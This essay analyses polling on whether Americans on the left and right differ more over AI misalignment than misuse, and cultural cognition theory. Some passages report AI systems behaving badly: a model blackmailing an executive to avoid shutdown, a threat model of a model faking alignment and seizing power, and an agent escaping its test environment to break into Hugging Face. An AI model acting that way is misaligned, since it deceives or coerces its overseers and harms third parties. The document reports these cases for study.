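# Why people across the political spectrum accept AI misuse as a danger, and why AI misalignment is more disputed

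## Two kinds of AI danger and what it means for one to divide people

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Two dangers get much of its attention. People may use AI systems to do harm, for instance to build a weapon or commit fraud, and AI systems may act against the wishes of the people who build and use them. Many in the field believe that people on both the left and the right are persuaded of the first danger but that audiences disagree about the second.

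The belief affects what advocates choose to say. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes 50 to 70 meetings that a pseudonymous advocate, Orpheus, held with US congressional staff in May and June 2023. Losing control of AI was rarely the main message. The staffers were more open to talk of extinction than Orpheus had expected, and Orpheus would probably emphasize loss of control more next time. ControlAI, an advocacy group, was told at the outset that lawmakers would never sign a statement calling AI an extinction risk. According to its report *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, about one in three of the lawmakers it briefed then backed the statement. Both accounts come from advocates judging their own meetings with people who had agreed to listen, and neither compares the left with the right. They show that the belief is common and can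 be too pessimistic, but not whether it is true.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. The system does what its user asks, and the harmful intent comes from the user.

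An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that misalignment can emerge from training with no adversary involved, and that it may get worse as systems become more capable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. A model placed in a simulated company read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

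Definitions of misalignment vary in breadth. CSIS counts even a chatbot that advises someone to walk to the car wash, because the advice departs from what the user wanted. Shah and colleagues reserve the word for cases where the system in some sense knows that it is acting against its developer's intent. Almost anyone who has used a chatbot has encountered misalignment in the broad sense, which leaves little for left and right to dispute, so the argument is about the serious cases.

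Loss of control is the outcome that people fear from misalignment, in which they can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto servers its developer did not own, where no one could shut it down. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But there is no agreed definition. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues (2025) looked for one that policymakers could use and did not find it. They instead proposed three degrees of loss of control: deviations that people can contain fairly easily, great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and permanent catastrophes such as human extinction.

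*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that people might still control a misaligned system if the safeguards around it are good enough. It also describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that oversight becomes impractical, even though no system resists them. The public argument is mostly about active loss of control, in which a system does resist.

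A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and to whom. In a misuse threat model, a terrorist might get past a chatbot's safeguards, obtain instructions for making a pathogen, then make it and release it in a city. Uuk and colleagues summarise a misalignment threat model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2022. In it, ordinary training produces an AI model that understands its own situation and learns to behave in whatever way earns reward, which includes appearing to share its trainers' aims. People come to trust it and deploy it, and it later seizes power to decide its own rewards permanently, which harms everyone.

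### Harms outside the pair, and cases that straddle it

AI can also cause harm in ways other than misuse and misalignment. The usual source for classifying these harms is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They found that analysts sorted harms into misuse and accidents, where "accident" meant any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways. Misalignment would fall under accidents, though they did not use the word. They argued for a third, structural perspective, which covers harm from the incentives and pressures around a technology.

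One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, although the crash looked like a failure of its vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Job losses from automation are structural too, since they can happen when every system works as designed and nobody misuses one. Shah, Dafoe and colleagues later distinguished simple mistakes from misalignment. An AI system running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance.

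Other cases are borderline. Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) to get a refund from an airline "whatever it takes", and the agent breaks into an employee's account to approve the claim. The traveller was careless but never asked for a break-in. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places this kind of negligence between accident and misuse, which seems right.

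Something close to this happened in July 2026, except that researchers had set the task. An agent running on OpenAI models was working on a cybersecurity test when it escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), disagreed, saying that the agent had a job to do and did it by cheating. In a letter to OpenAI, quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the Republican senator Josh Hawley complained of "AI models going rogue" and also called the company's conduct "reckless". A pollster who asked voters about this incident would struggle to tell which of the two dangers their answers were about.

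Some researchers would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Richard Ngo argues in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that people will misuse agents by sending them off to pursue a goal, and that what follows will look much the same as if the agents had chosen the goal themselves. Much of the defensive work, such as monitoring for bad behaviour, is also the same. Ngo prefers to speak of "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, whether humans or AIs are in charge. He also has a hunch, for which he gives no data, that Democrats worry more about small actors with powerful AI and Republicans more about large ones. If he is right, the parties differ over which actors they fear, and that difference applies to both misuse and misalignment.

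There is still a good technical reason to distinguish misuse from misalignment, because reducing misalignment can make misuse worse. An AI system that faithfully serves its user will also serve a malicious one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches would not. The first step, where Ngo sees the only difference, is also the one that matters for a study of public opinion, because the common belief is that people react differently to a person who uses AI to do harm than to an AI with aims of its own.

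### Two claims in one

The belief contains two claims that a survey can test separately. The first is that more people credit misuse than misalignment, where crediting a danger means thinking it likely enough to take seriously. The second is that the left and the right differ more over misalignment than over misuse. The first claim is about the *level*, which is the share of all people who credit a danger. The second is about the *gap*, which is the difference in that share between two groups, such as the left and the right.

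Either can be true without the other. Take an invented country with equal numbers of people on the left and the right.

| Danger | Left | Right | Level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 84% | 72% | 78% | 12 points |
| Misalignment | 56% | 50% | 53% | 6 points |

The level is 25 points higher for misuse, so the claim about level is true, but the claim about the gap is false because left and right are closer together on misalignment than on misuse.

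If two people in this country are picked at random, the chance that they disagree about a danger is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the level of acceptance. This is about 34% for misuse and 50% for misalignment. Misalignment therefore divides people more, but hardly along political lines. An advocate touring the country would see more arguments at talks about misalignment and could easily mistake them for a political divide. The distinction matters because doubt spread across both camps may need quite a different remedy from doubt concentrated in one.

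Gaps between camps are also hard to compare. When nearly everyone accepts a danger, the gap can only be small. If 96% of people accept misuse as a danger, two camps of equal size can differ by at most 8 points. Comparing two gaps combines the sampling error in four percentages. If each figure in the table came from a separate sample of 500 people, the 6-point difference between the gaps would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points. Asking the same people both questions usually narrows the margin, but many polls are still too small to establish that one gap is larger than another.

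Lower public concern about misalignment would not show that people are reasoning badly, either. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the outcome is unlikely. They add that dangers with simpler causes may look better supported even when they are no worse.

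### What a poll question measures

Believing in a danger can mean at least five things: thinking it likely, thinking it serious, worrying about it, ranking it above other issues, or supporting a policy against it. News reports of polls tend not to distinguish between them.

Experts' views show most clearly that a danger can seem grave without seeming likely. Nearly all the AI leaders in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said their biggest private fear was a killer pathogen made with AI's help, a scenario that the article calls plausible but not likely. The same article reports a study in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%. Someone who holds that view could truthfully tell a pollster that catastrophe is unlikely and also that nothing matters more. Analysts sometimes deliberately separate likelihood from severity. For example,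 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a method that judges only how likely a given misuse is and leaves its severity to other work.

People can make either judgment without feeling worried. The priority they give AI also depends on their other concerns, so a person may sincerely fear AI and still vote on rents. The message test in Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, with 1,063 respondents, found that existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children mobilised them most. This is evidence about what moves people to act, not about how many think extinction is possible. People can also support a policy without being worried. The first round of research behind Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried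 about catastrophe.

So a partisan gap can appear on one measure and not on another. In a survey of concern about 16 AI issues by the organisation Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Yet in an American survey reported in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. These results are compatible, because people can be equally uneasy about AI and still disagree about the role of government. The contrast is only suggestive, though, since the surveys differ in more than their questions.

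### Left and right, measured three ways

Surveys also differ in how they group people. The simplest measure is party, whether a respondent identifies as a Democrat, a Republican or neither. Ideology is a position on a line from left to right, or in American surveys from liberal to conservative. Worldview is a position on two scales. One runs from comfort with rank and authority (hierarchy) to the wish to level them (equality). The other runs from the view that people should fend for themselves (individualism) to the view that society should look after its members (community).

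The three overlap but are not interchangeable. A businessman who wants less government interference and a churchgoer who wants the community to protect its children may both vote Republican and call themselves conservative, yet be far apart on the second scale. AI seems to bring out such differences. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a loose movement of AI sceptics whose objections range from copyright and child protection to unemployment and theology. In Congress, Hawley is alarmed about rogue models, while on the left Bernie Sanders, the independent from Vermont, reportedly plans a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to IAPP.

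The choice of measure can therefore determine whether misalignment appears to divide people. Suppose that 30% of individualist Republicans and 70% of community-minded Republicans accept misalignment as a danger, and that the two groups are equal in size. Then 50% of Republicans accept it overall. If 50% of Democrats do too, there is no gap between the parties, even though Republicans with different worldviews differ by 40 percentage points.

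Researchers and advocates offer four main explanations for any remaining difference in how people view the two dangers. The first is cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's own group. The second is that a terrorist with a chatbot is easier to imagine than a machine with its own aims, which would lower belief in misalignment on both the left and the right. The third is that people reject warnings about misalignment when they dislike or distrust the person giving them. The fourth is solution aversion, in which people doubt a danger because they dislike the proposed remedy, such as heavy regulation of AI companies.

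## The view that the public is barely divided

The division that these explanations try to account for may be small. In American polls from the autumn of 2026, large numbers of people in both parties were worried about AI, including about systems that act on their own. Anyone who thinks misalignment divides left and right would need to find evidence of it in more detailed data.

### Humans using AI, or AI acting alone

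Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) comes closest of any survey to comparing concern about misuse with concern about misalignment. Pollsters asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% said unprompted that neither would harm humanity.

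That supports the claim about level, but less strongly than it might seem, because the question made people choose between two fears. Someone who puts autonomous agents second may still be very afraid of them. In the same poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The words "could potentially" make that concern easy to agree with, and the question doesn't specify whether a person or the system itself would be to blame. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a poll from the same month, most Americans worried specifically that AI models will act on their own to harm people. So most people can worry about misalignment even while more people put misuse first.

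Quinnipiac's question could also test the claim about the gap. If Republicans chose human users by a much wider margin than Democrats did, that would directly support the common belief, while similar margins would count against it. But the headline figures from Quinnipiac and CBS News combine all adults, so they cannot show how the parties' margins compare.

In a third, slightly more relevant poll, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults in late September how important it was for the US government to take various actions on AI. They drew the sample from a panel designed to represent the country, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. About 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important to ensure that AI stays under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing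 too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both, but gives no percentages by party.

Most people in both parties can agree on an issue while a large gap remains between the parties. The AP-NORC figure of 80% overall agreement makes it very unlikely that either party is indifferent to human control, but two camps of equal size could still be as much as 40 percentage points apart. In another Quinnipiac result, 86% of adults would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, which limits the gap between equal camps to at most 28 points.

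It is also unclear what people had in mind when they said that AI should stay under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the AP, brought up *The Terminator*. Others may have been thinking of something more ordinary, such as a bank's software turning down a loan. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. People can insist on supervision because software makes mistakes, without believing that it might ever resist being switched off. The 8 in 10 figure is therefore only weak evidence that people who want human control think they could lose it.

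### Fear of extinction, party by party

In September 2026, Politico asked over 2,000 adults how likely it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a "moderate" chance. Harris and Trump voters were evenly represented among the 17% of Americans who were "almost certain" it could.

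Two other polls found somewhat wider gaps. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) polled 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 9 and 13 October. WKJC's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans said the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares people by ideology instead of party. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity.

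The left is more worried in each poll, by 10, 16 or 17 points. These differences are real, but they are small compared with the disagreement within each party. In the ABC poll, a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican have about a 45% chance of disagreeing about whether the risk of extinction is high. For two Democrats the chance is 48%, because Democrats are more evenly split than Republicans.

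Poll results depend more on wording than on party. About two-thirds of the public see at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, but only a third call the risk of extinction high. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The level for Quinnipiac's question is 46 points higher. The later date and different sample may explain some of the difference, but pollsters can clearly get a high or low number from either party by changing the wording.

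These questions don't specify how AI could end humanity, so they don't separate fear of misalignment from fear of misuse. A respondent who pictures terrorists releasing an engineered pathogen gives the same answer as one who pictures an AI system seizing power. More Americans worry about human users than about autonomous agents, so a fair number of those who fear extinction may be thinking of misuse.

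### Danger and regulation

The parties are further apart on regulation. Between 16 June and 19 July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked the same 1,320 adults about both AI's effects and its regulation. The full results are in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In the survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount. When asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive, negative or equally both, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative impact. With the survey's weighting taken into account, each gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 22-point gap on regulation is well outside that margin, while the 5-point gap on impact could easily be zero.

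People's outlook on AI varied more with how much they used it than with their party. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact, compared with 29% of heavy users. This 25-point gap is five times the gap between the parties. Views on regulation varied more by party than by use, as non-users were only 8 points more likely than heavy users to say that the government had done too little.

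Some coverage has understated the partisan gap on AI regulation. In Annenberg's earlier survey, from February and March 2026, the figures for the two parties were 77% and 53%, a gap of 24 points. ScienceBlog wrote that partisan gaps on other issues run from 65 to 76 points but that on AI regulation the gap "shrinks to almost nothing". The article seems to have confused two questions. Annenberg had also asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have handled AI regulation better. The 65-point gap that ScienceBlog attributed to another issue was therefore the gap on AI regulation. It was the smallest of the eight, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

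Partisanship probably explains why people who roughly agree about AI's effects disagree about what the government has done. In 2026 "the government" meant a Republican administration, so a Democrat who said that it had done too little may have been judging the administration as much as the technology. Other polls fit this reading. CBS News (2026) polled about 2,060 adults in May and found Republicans far more confident than Democrats that US government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found a similar difference in trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. The parties nearly agree when pollsters ask what the rules should be. They did so when Rutgers asked whether AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, and when Navigator Research's *Views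 of AI and data centers* asked whether there should be more regulation to limit its harm to society.

| What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| US policy will make sure AI is used appropriately (CBS News) | 20% | 52% | 32 points |
| They trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 36% | 54% | 18 points |
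| AI should be strictly regulated (Rutgers) | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 63% | 59% | 4 points |

The first three rows cover how people think the government is doing or will do, and the last two cover what they want. Pew also found that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Many more Democrats trusted the EU than trusted their own country to do this. Democrats' low trust in Washington evidently did not extend to all regulators.

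This explanation is incomplete, because some remedies divide the parties even when the question doesn't mention the government's record. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters agreed that AI was now advanced enough that its development should be paused. That 14-point gap is larger than the one over whether AI might destroy humanity. The 22-point gap in the Annenberg survey is still poor evidence that Republicans doubt the danger, because elsewhere in the same survey they were almost as pessimistic about AI as Democrats.

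### How the parties changed places

Until 2025, Republicans were always more likely than Democrats to say that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, a question Pew has asked Americans since 2021. In 2021 only 31% of Democrats said so. In Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, the parties were level.

Polls in 2023 gave good evidence that the left and right barely differed over the risk of human extinction from AI. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) summarised a YouGov poll from that August, in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov's question about concern that year also found a three-point gap, with conservatives slightly more worried than liberals.

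| What respondents said | Earlier: left | Earlier: right | Later: left | Later: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2023 and 2025 (Pew Research Center) | 46% | 59% | 51% | 50% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 and 2026 (YouGov) | 42% | 45% | 61% | 44% |
| Confident in AI to act in the public interest, late 2024 and 2026 (Rutgers) | 56% | 45% | 44% | 56% |

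The sharpest change was in the Rutgers surveys, where Democrats went from 11 points more confident than Republicans to 12 points less in under two years. Overall confidence hardly changed, and was 46% in 2026, so the national figure alone does not show this reversal. Rutgers did not choose its respondents at random, which makes its percentages less reliable than Pew's. But a flaw in the sample would explain the reversal only if it had affected the two parties differently in 2024 and 2026, which seems unlikely for a swing this large.

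All three surveys show the left becoming more worried relative to the right, but they differ on which side changed. In Pew's figures, concern fell by 9 points among Republicans after 2023 and rose among Democrats. In YouGov's, concern stayed the same among conservatives and rose among liberals. The surveys also cover different worries, so a conservative could have become more relaxed about AI in daily life while remaining just as worried that AI could end the world.

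The change of president in January 2025 may well explain part of this. People may trust a technology more when their own side is in charge of overseeing it, and Rutgers ran one of its two surveys before the handover and the other after. But it can't be the only cause, because Pew recorded its largest rise in Democratic concern, 15 points, between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. We can't tell from these polls how much the handover contributed.

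The gap seems to have widened again during 2026. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI development was moving too fast. About three weeks later, the figures for a similar question were 71% and 66% (YouGov, 2026). In late September, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. If these figures are comparable, the gap grew from between 5 and 9 points to about 25, almost entirely because fewer Republicans thought the pace was too fast.

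Between the two polls, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", opposed one. Republicans may have taken their cue from him, which would bear on the explanation based on distrust of the messenger. However, YouGov and NORC recruit their respondents differently, and two pollsters can get different answers even in the same week. Annenberg, which interviewed mostly the same people in both of its surveys, found that the gap between the parties did not widen between the spring and July. The gap on regulation went from 24 points to 22, and the gap on AI's impact from 7 to 5. If the parties did move apart over the pace of development, they probably did so after the July survey.

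Opinion on AI may be easy to shift because so few people have made it part of their politics. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI among their top two. Neither party has much of a reputation on the subject. About 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to do so. Voters could quickly divide along party lines if their leaders did, or not divide at all if the leaders of both parties warned about the danger.

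### Which harms separate the parties

Republicans and Democrats tend to give similar answers to general questions about AI. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw at least some risk to society from AI. Differences appear when pollsters ask about particular harms, and the widest are not about misalignment.

In the ABC poll, the widest reported partisan gap was over economic inequality, with 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk that AI would increase it. That 30-point gap is almost twice the one over extinction. In Annenberg's survey from June and July, the widest gap was over the environment, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact. Jobs came next, with a gap of 16 points. Americans were divided by party over inequality and the environment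 long before chatbots, and those divisions seem to have carried over to AI. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on concern about AI overall, but it also found that conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

This counts against the common belief that misalignment is the divisive danger. The harms that divide Americans most are mainly structural, meaning they can arise without a malicious user or a misaligned AI.

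But the belief is about misalignment compared with misuse, and the polls are less useful for that comparison. The ABC poll asked about one harm that many people would call misuse, and 73% of adults, including majorities in every party, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. But that wording covers both a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank and an agent that breaks in by itself, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The parties could also differ by more than 40 points and still each have a majority.

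Annenberg's question about personal privacy and data security is another partial substitute, since thieves and fraudsters are among the people who threaten both. Seventy-four percent of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected AI's impact on privacy and data security to be negative, a gap of 9 points. The gap was also 9 points for children's safety online, and it was 12 for the accuracy of news and information online. The ABC poll's closest items to misalignment are extinction, where the gap was 16 points, and people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which resembles the passive kind of loss of control. The latter worried 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, a gap of 13 points.

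These numbers slightly support the common belief, with gaps of about 9 to 12 points for harms that resemble misuse and 13 to 16 for harms that resemble misalignment, but the difference is too small to rely on. One pollster collected the first set in the summer, and another collected the second in October, after a season of political argument about slowing AI down. The questions also differ, since expecting a negative impact is a milder judgment than seeing a high risk. And the 9-point gap over privacy has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true gap could be as large as the one over extinction.

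To settle the matter, a pollster would need to ask the same people separately, in matching words, how worried they are about humans using AI to do harm and about AI doing harm by itself, and then report the answers by party. Quinnipiac asked about both dangers but made respondents choose between them, so even a party breakdown would show only which danger people in each party feared more, not how many feared each.

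More Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone, so the claim about the level of concern holds, at least for them. The claim about the gap between left and right is partly correct. The two sides now differ by 10 to 17 points over whether AI might end humanity, according to polls from September and October 2026, though majorities or large minorities on both sides take the possibility seriously. It is still unknown whether they differ less over misuse. The view that the public is barely divided described Americans' fear of extinction well in 2023, but it has become less accurate since, mostly because liberals became more afraid.

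## The view that worldview decides which dangers people believe

The theory of cultural cognition is one explanation of why old divisions over inequality and the environment have spread to AI. Its supporters hold that people judge a warning partly by whom it blames, usually without noticing. People tend to doubt a warning that blames those they admire and to believe one that blames those they already dislike.

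### How societies select their dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the original idea in *Risk and Culture* (1982). The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, reduces their argument to two claims. The first is that belief in a danger can protect one way of life and threaten another, because once a group agrees that an activity harms everyone, its members can blame and restrict the people who engage in it. The second is that people tend to adopt the beliefs about danger that protect their own way of life. On this view, people who disagree about whether a power station is safe are also disagreeing about what a good society looks like.

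Their main example was the environment. People who prize individual enterprise have a reason to doubt warnings about pollution, because acting on them would mean restricting business. People who are comfortable with hierarchy have a different reason to doubt them, because the warnings imply that those in charge have been incompetent. People who value equality and community already tend to see industry as selfish and unfair, so they can easily believe that it is dangerous too.

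Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold such beliefs because the beliefs help their group's way of life survive. Many social scientists distrust explanations of this kind, which treat a group as though it had purposes of its own. Kahan and his collaborators instead looked for causes in individual psychology. To test these possible causes, they first had to measure people's worldviews.

### Measuring a worldview

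In the early 1990s Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, built a separate survey scale for each worldview. Respondents fairly often scored high on scales for worldviews that were supposed to be incompatible. If someone counts as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, the theory implies nothing about which dangers that person will believe in. Kahan and his collaborators avoided this problem by putting each pair of opposites at opposite ends of one scale. The full questionnaire for the two scales has about 30 statements, and respondents say how strongly they agree or disagree with each.

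| Sample statement | Agreeing moves a person towards |
|---|---|
| "The women's rights movement has gone too far" | Hierarchy |
| "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal" | Equality |
| "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" | Individualism |
| "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met" | Community |

Together, the two scales place a person in one of four groups. Disputes about the environment and technology are mostly between hierarchical individualists and people who favour both equality and community, whom Kahan calls egalitarian communitarians.

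Worldview overlaps with party less than one might expect. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) found that the average hierarchical individualist in their American sample was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican. The average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democrat.

### From values to beliefs

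The most basic mechanism is identity-protective cognition, which means fitting one's beliefs to those of a group one depends on. Kahan and colleagues argue that an ordinary person's beliefs about climate change have no effect on the climate but can greatly affect that person's friendships and career. Their examples are an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax, either of whom might lose the goodwill of colleagues. People don't have to calculate this consciously, because they pick up what their group believes and find it persuasive.

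The same reasoning applies to AI, since one voter's opinion of misalignment won't change what AI companies build. But the pressure to conform is probably weaker than it is on climate change. Few Americans rank AI among their most important issues, and people are unlikely to offend their friends over a subject on which those friends have no settled view.

Another mechanism is biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that suits them and find fault with evidence that doesn't. Two people who read the same balanced account can then end up further apart than they began. Kahan describes an experiment on nanotechnology with about 1,850 subjects. About 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, which is the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. Among subjects who received no information, about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians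 thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read balanced information about the benefits and risks, 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thought so. The subjects had hardly any opinions about nanotechnology to defend, so they seem to have drawn on a general attitude to industry and technology.

The experiment also suggests caution in interpreting AI polls. People who already knew about nanotechnology viewed it more favorably, but they were also unusually unworried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and guns, which learning about nanotechnology can't have caused. Hierarchical individualists were more likely both to have read about nanotechnology and to think most such things safe. The pattern therefore doesn't support some observers' conclusion that the public would warm to nanotechnology as more people heard about it. Heavy users of AI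 are much less pessimistic about it than non-users, and that difference too may have more to do with who takes up AI than with what they learn from using it.

The third mechanism concerns whom people trust. Hardly anyone can check for themselves how dangerous nuclear waste is, so people rely on experts, and they tend to think experts who seem to share their values are knowledgeable and honest.

### Who counts as an expert

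Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested this in a study published in 2011. Subjects imagined that a friend wanted to read up on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns, and had asked them whether the author of a book was a trustworthy expert. Each author had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied only the book excerpt that subjects read. For instance, some subjects read that a Berkeley professor of nuclear engineering thought burying nuclear waste deep underground was safe, while others read that the same professor thought it was dangerous.

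According to Kahan, participants were overwhelmingly more likely to call the author an expert when the excerpt matched the view typical of their worldview. In a large representative survey of American adults, the researchers also asked what most scientists believed about the three topics. Both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought most scientists agreed with them, including on every question where the National Academy had reported otherwise. Both groups evidently cared what scientists thought, since both misjudged it in their own favor. If the same happens with AI, telling people that leading researchers fear a loss of control may do little to resolve the dispute, because listeners can decide that those researchers are not the real experts.

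### One argument from different mouths

The experiment on vaccines is more informative about trust, because the researchers varied the speaker as well as the argument. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, studied 1,538 American adults in 2007. HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, and several states were considering making the vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls. One group of 254 people gave their opinions without reading anything. Another 252 read one argument for vaccination and one against, with neither attributed to anyone. The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments under the photographs and book lists of two invented policy experts.

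Each of these four experts represented a different combination of values, and the researchers had checked beforehand that people could guess their outlooks. The hierarchical individualist's books included *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*. All four experts were white men, so that race and sex would not affect the result. The computer matched experts to arguments at random.

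The table gives estimated scores on a four-point scale, where a higher number means seeing more risk relative to benefit.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, unnamed | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Both arguments, each from the expected side | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both arguments, with the sides swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
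| Both arguments, from experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Reading the arguments more than tripled the gap, and swapping the speakers nearly removed it. The difference between the expected and swapped versions is 0.67, with a margin of error of about 0.5, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. The first two rows come from April and the other three from August, so comparisons between the two sets are weaker than comparisons within either. Kahan and colleagues calculated the scores from a statistical model of how closely each reader's values matched the experts', rather than simply averaging the responses of people who saw each pairing.

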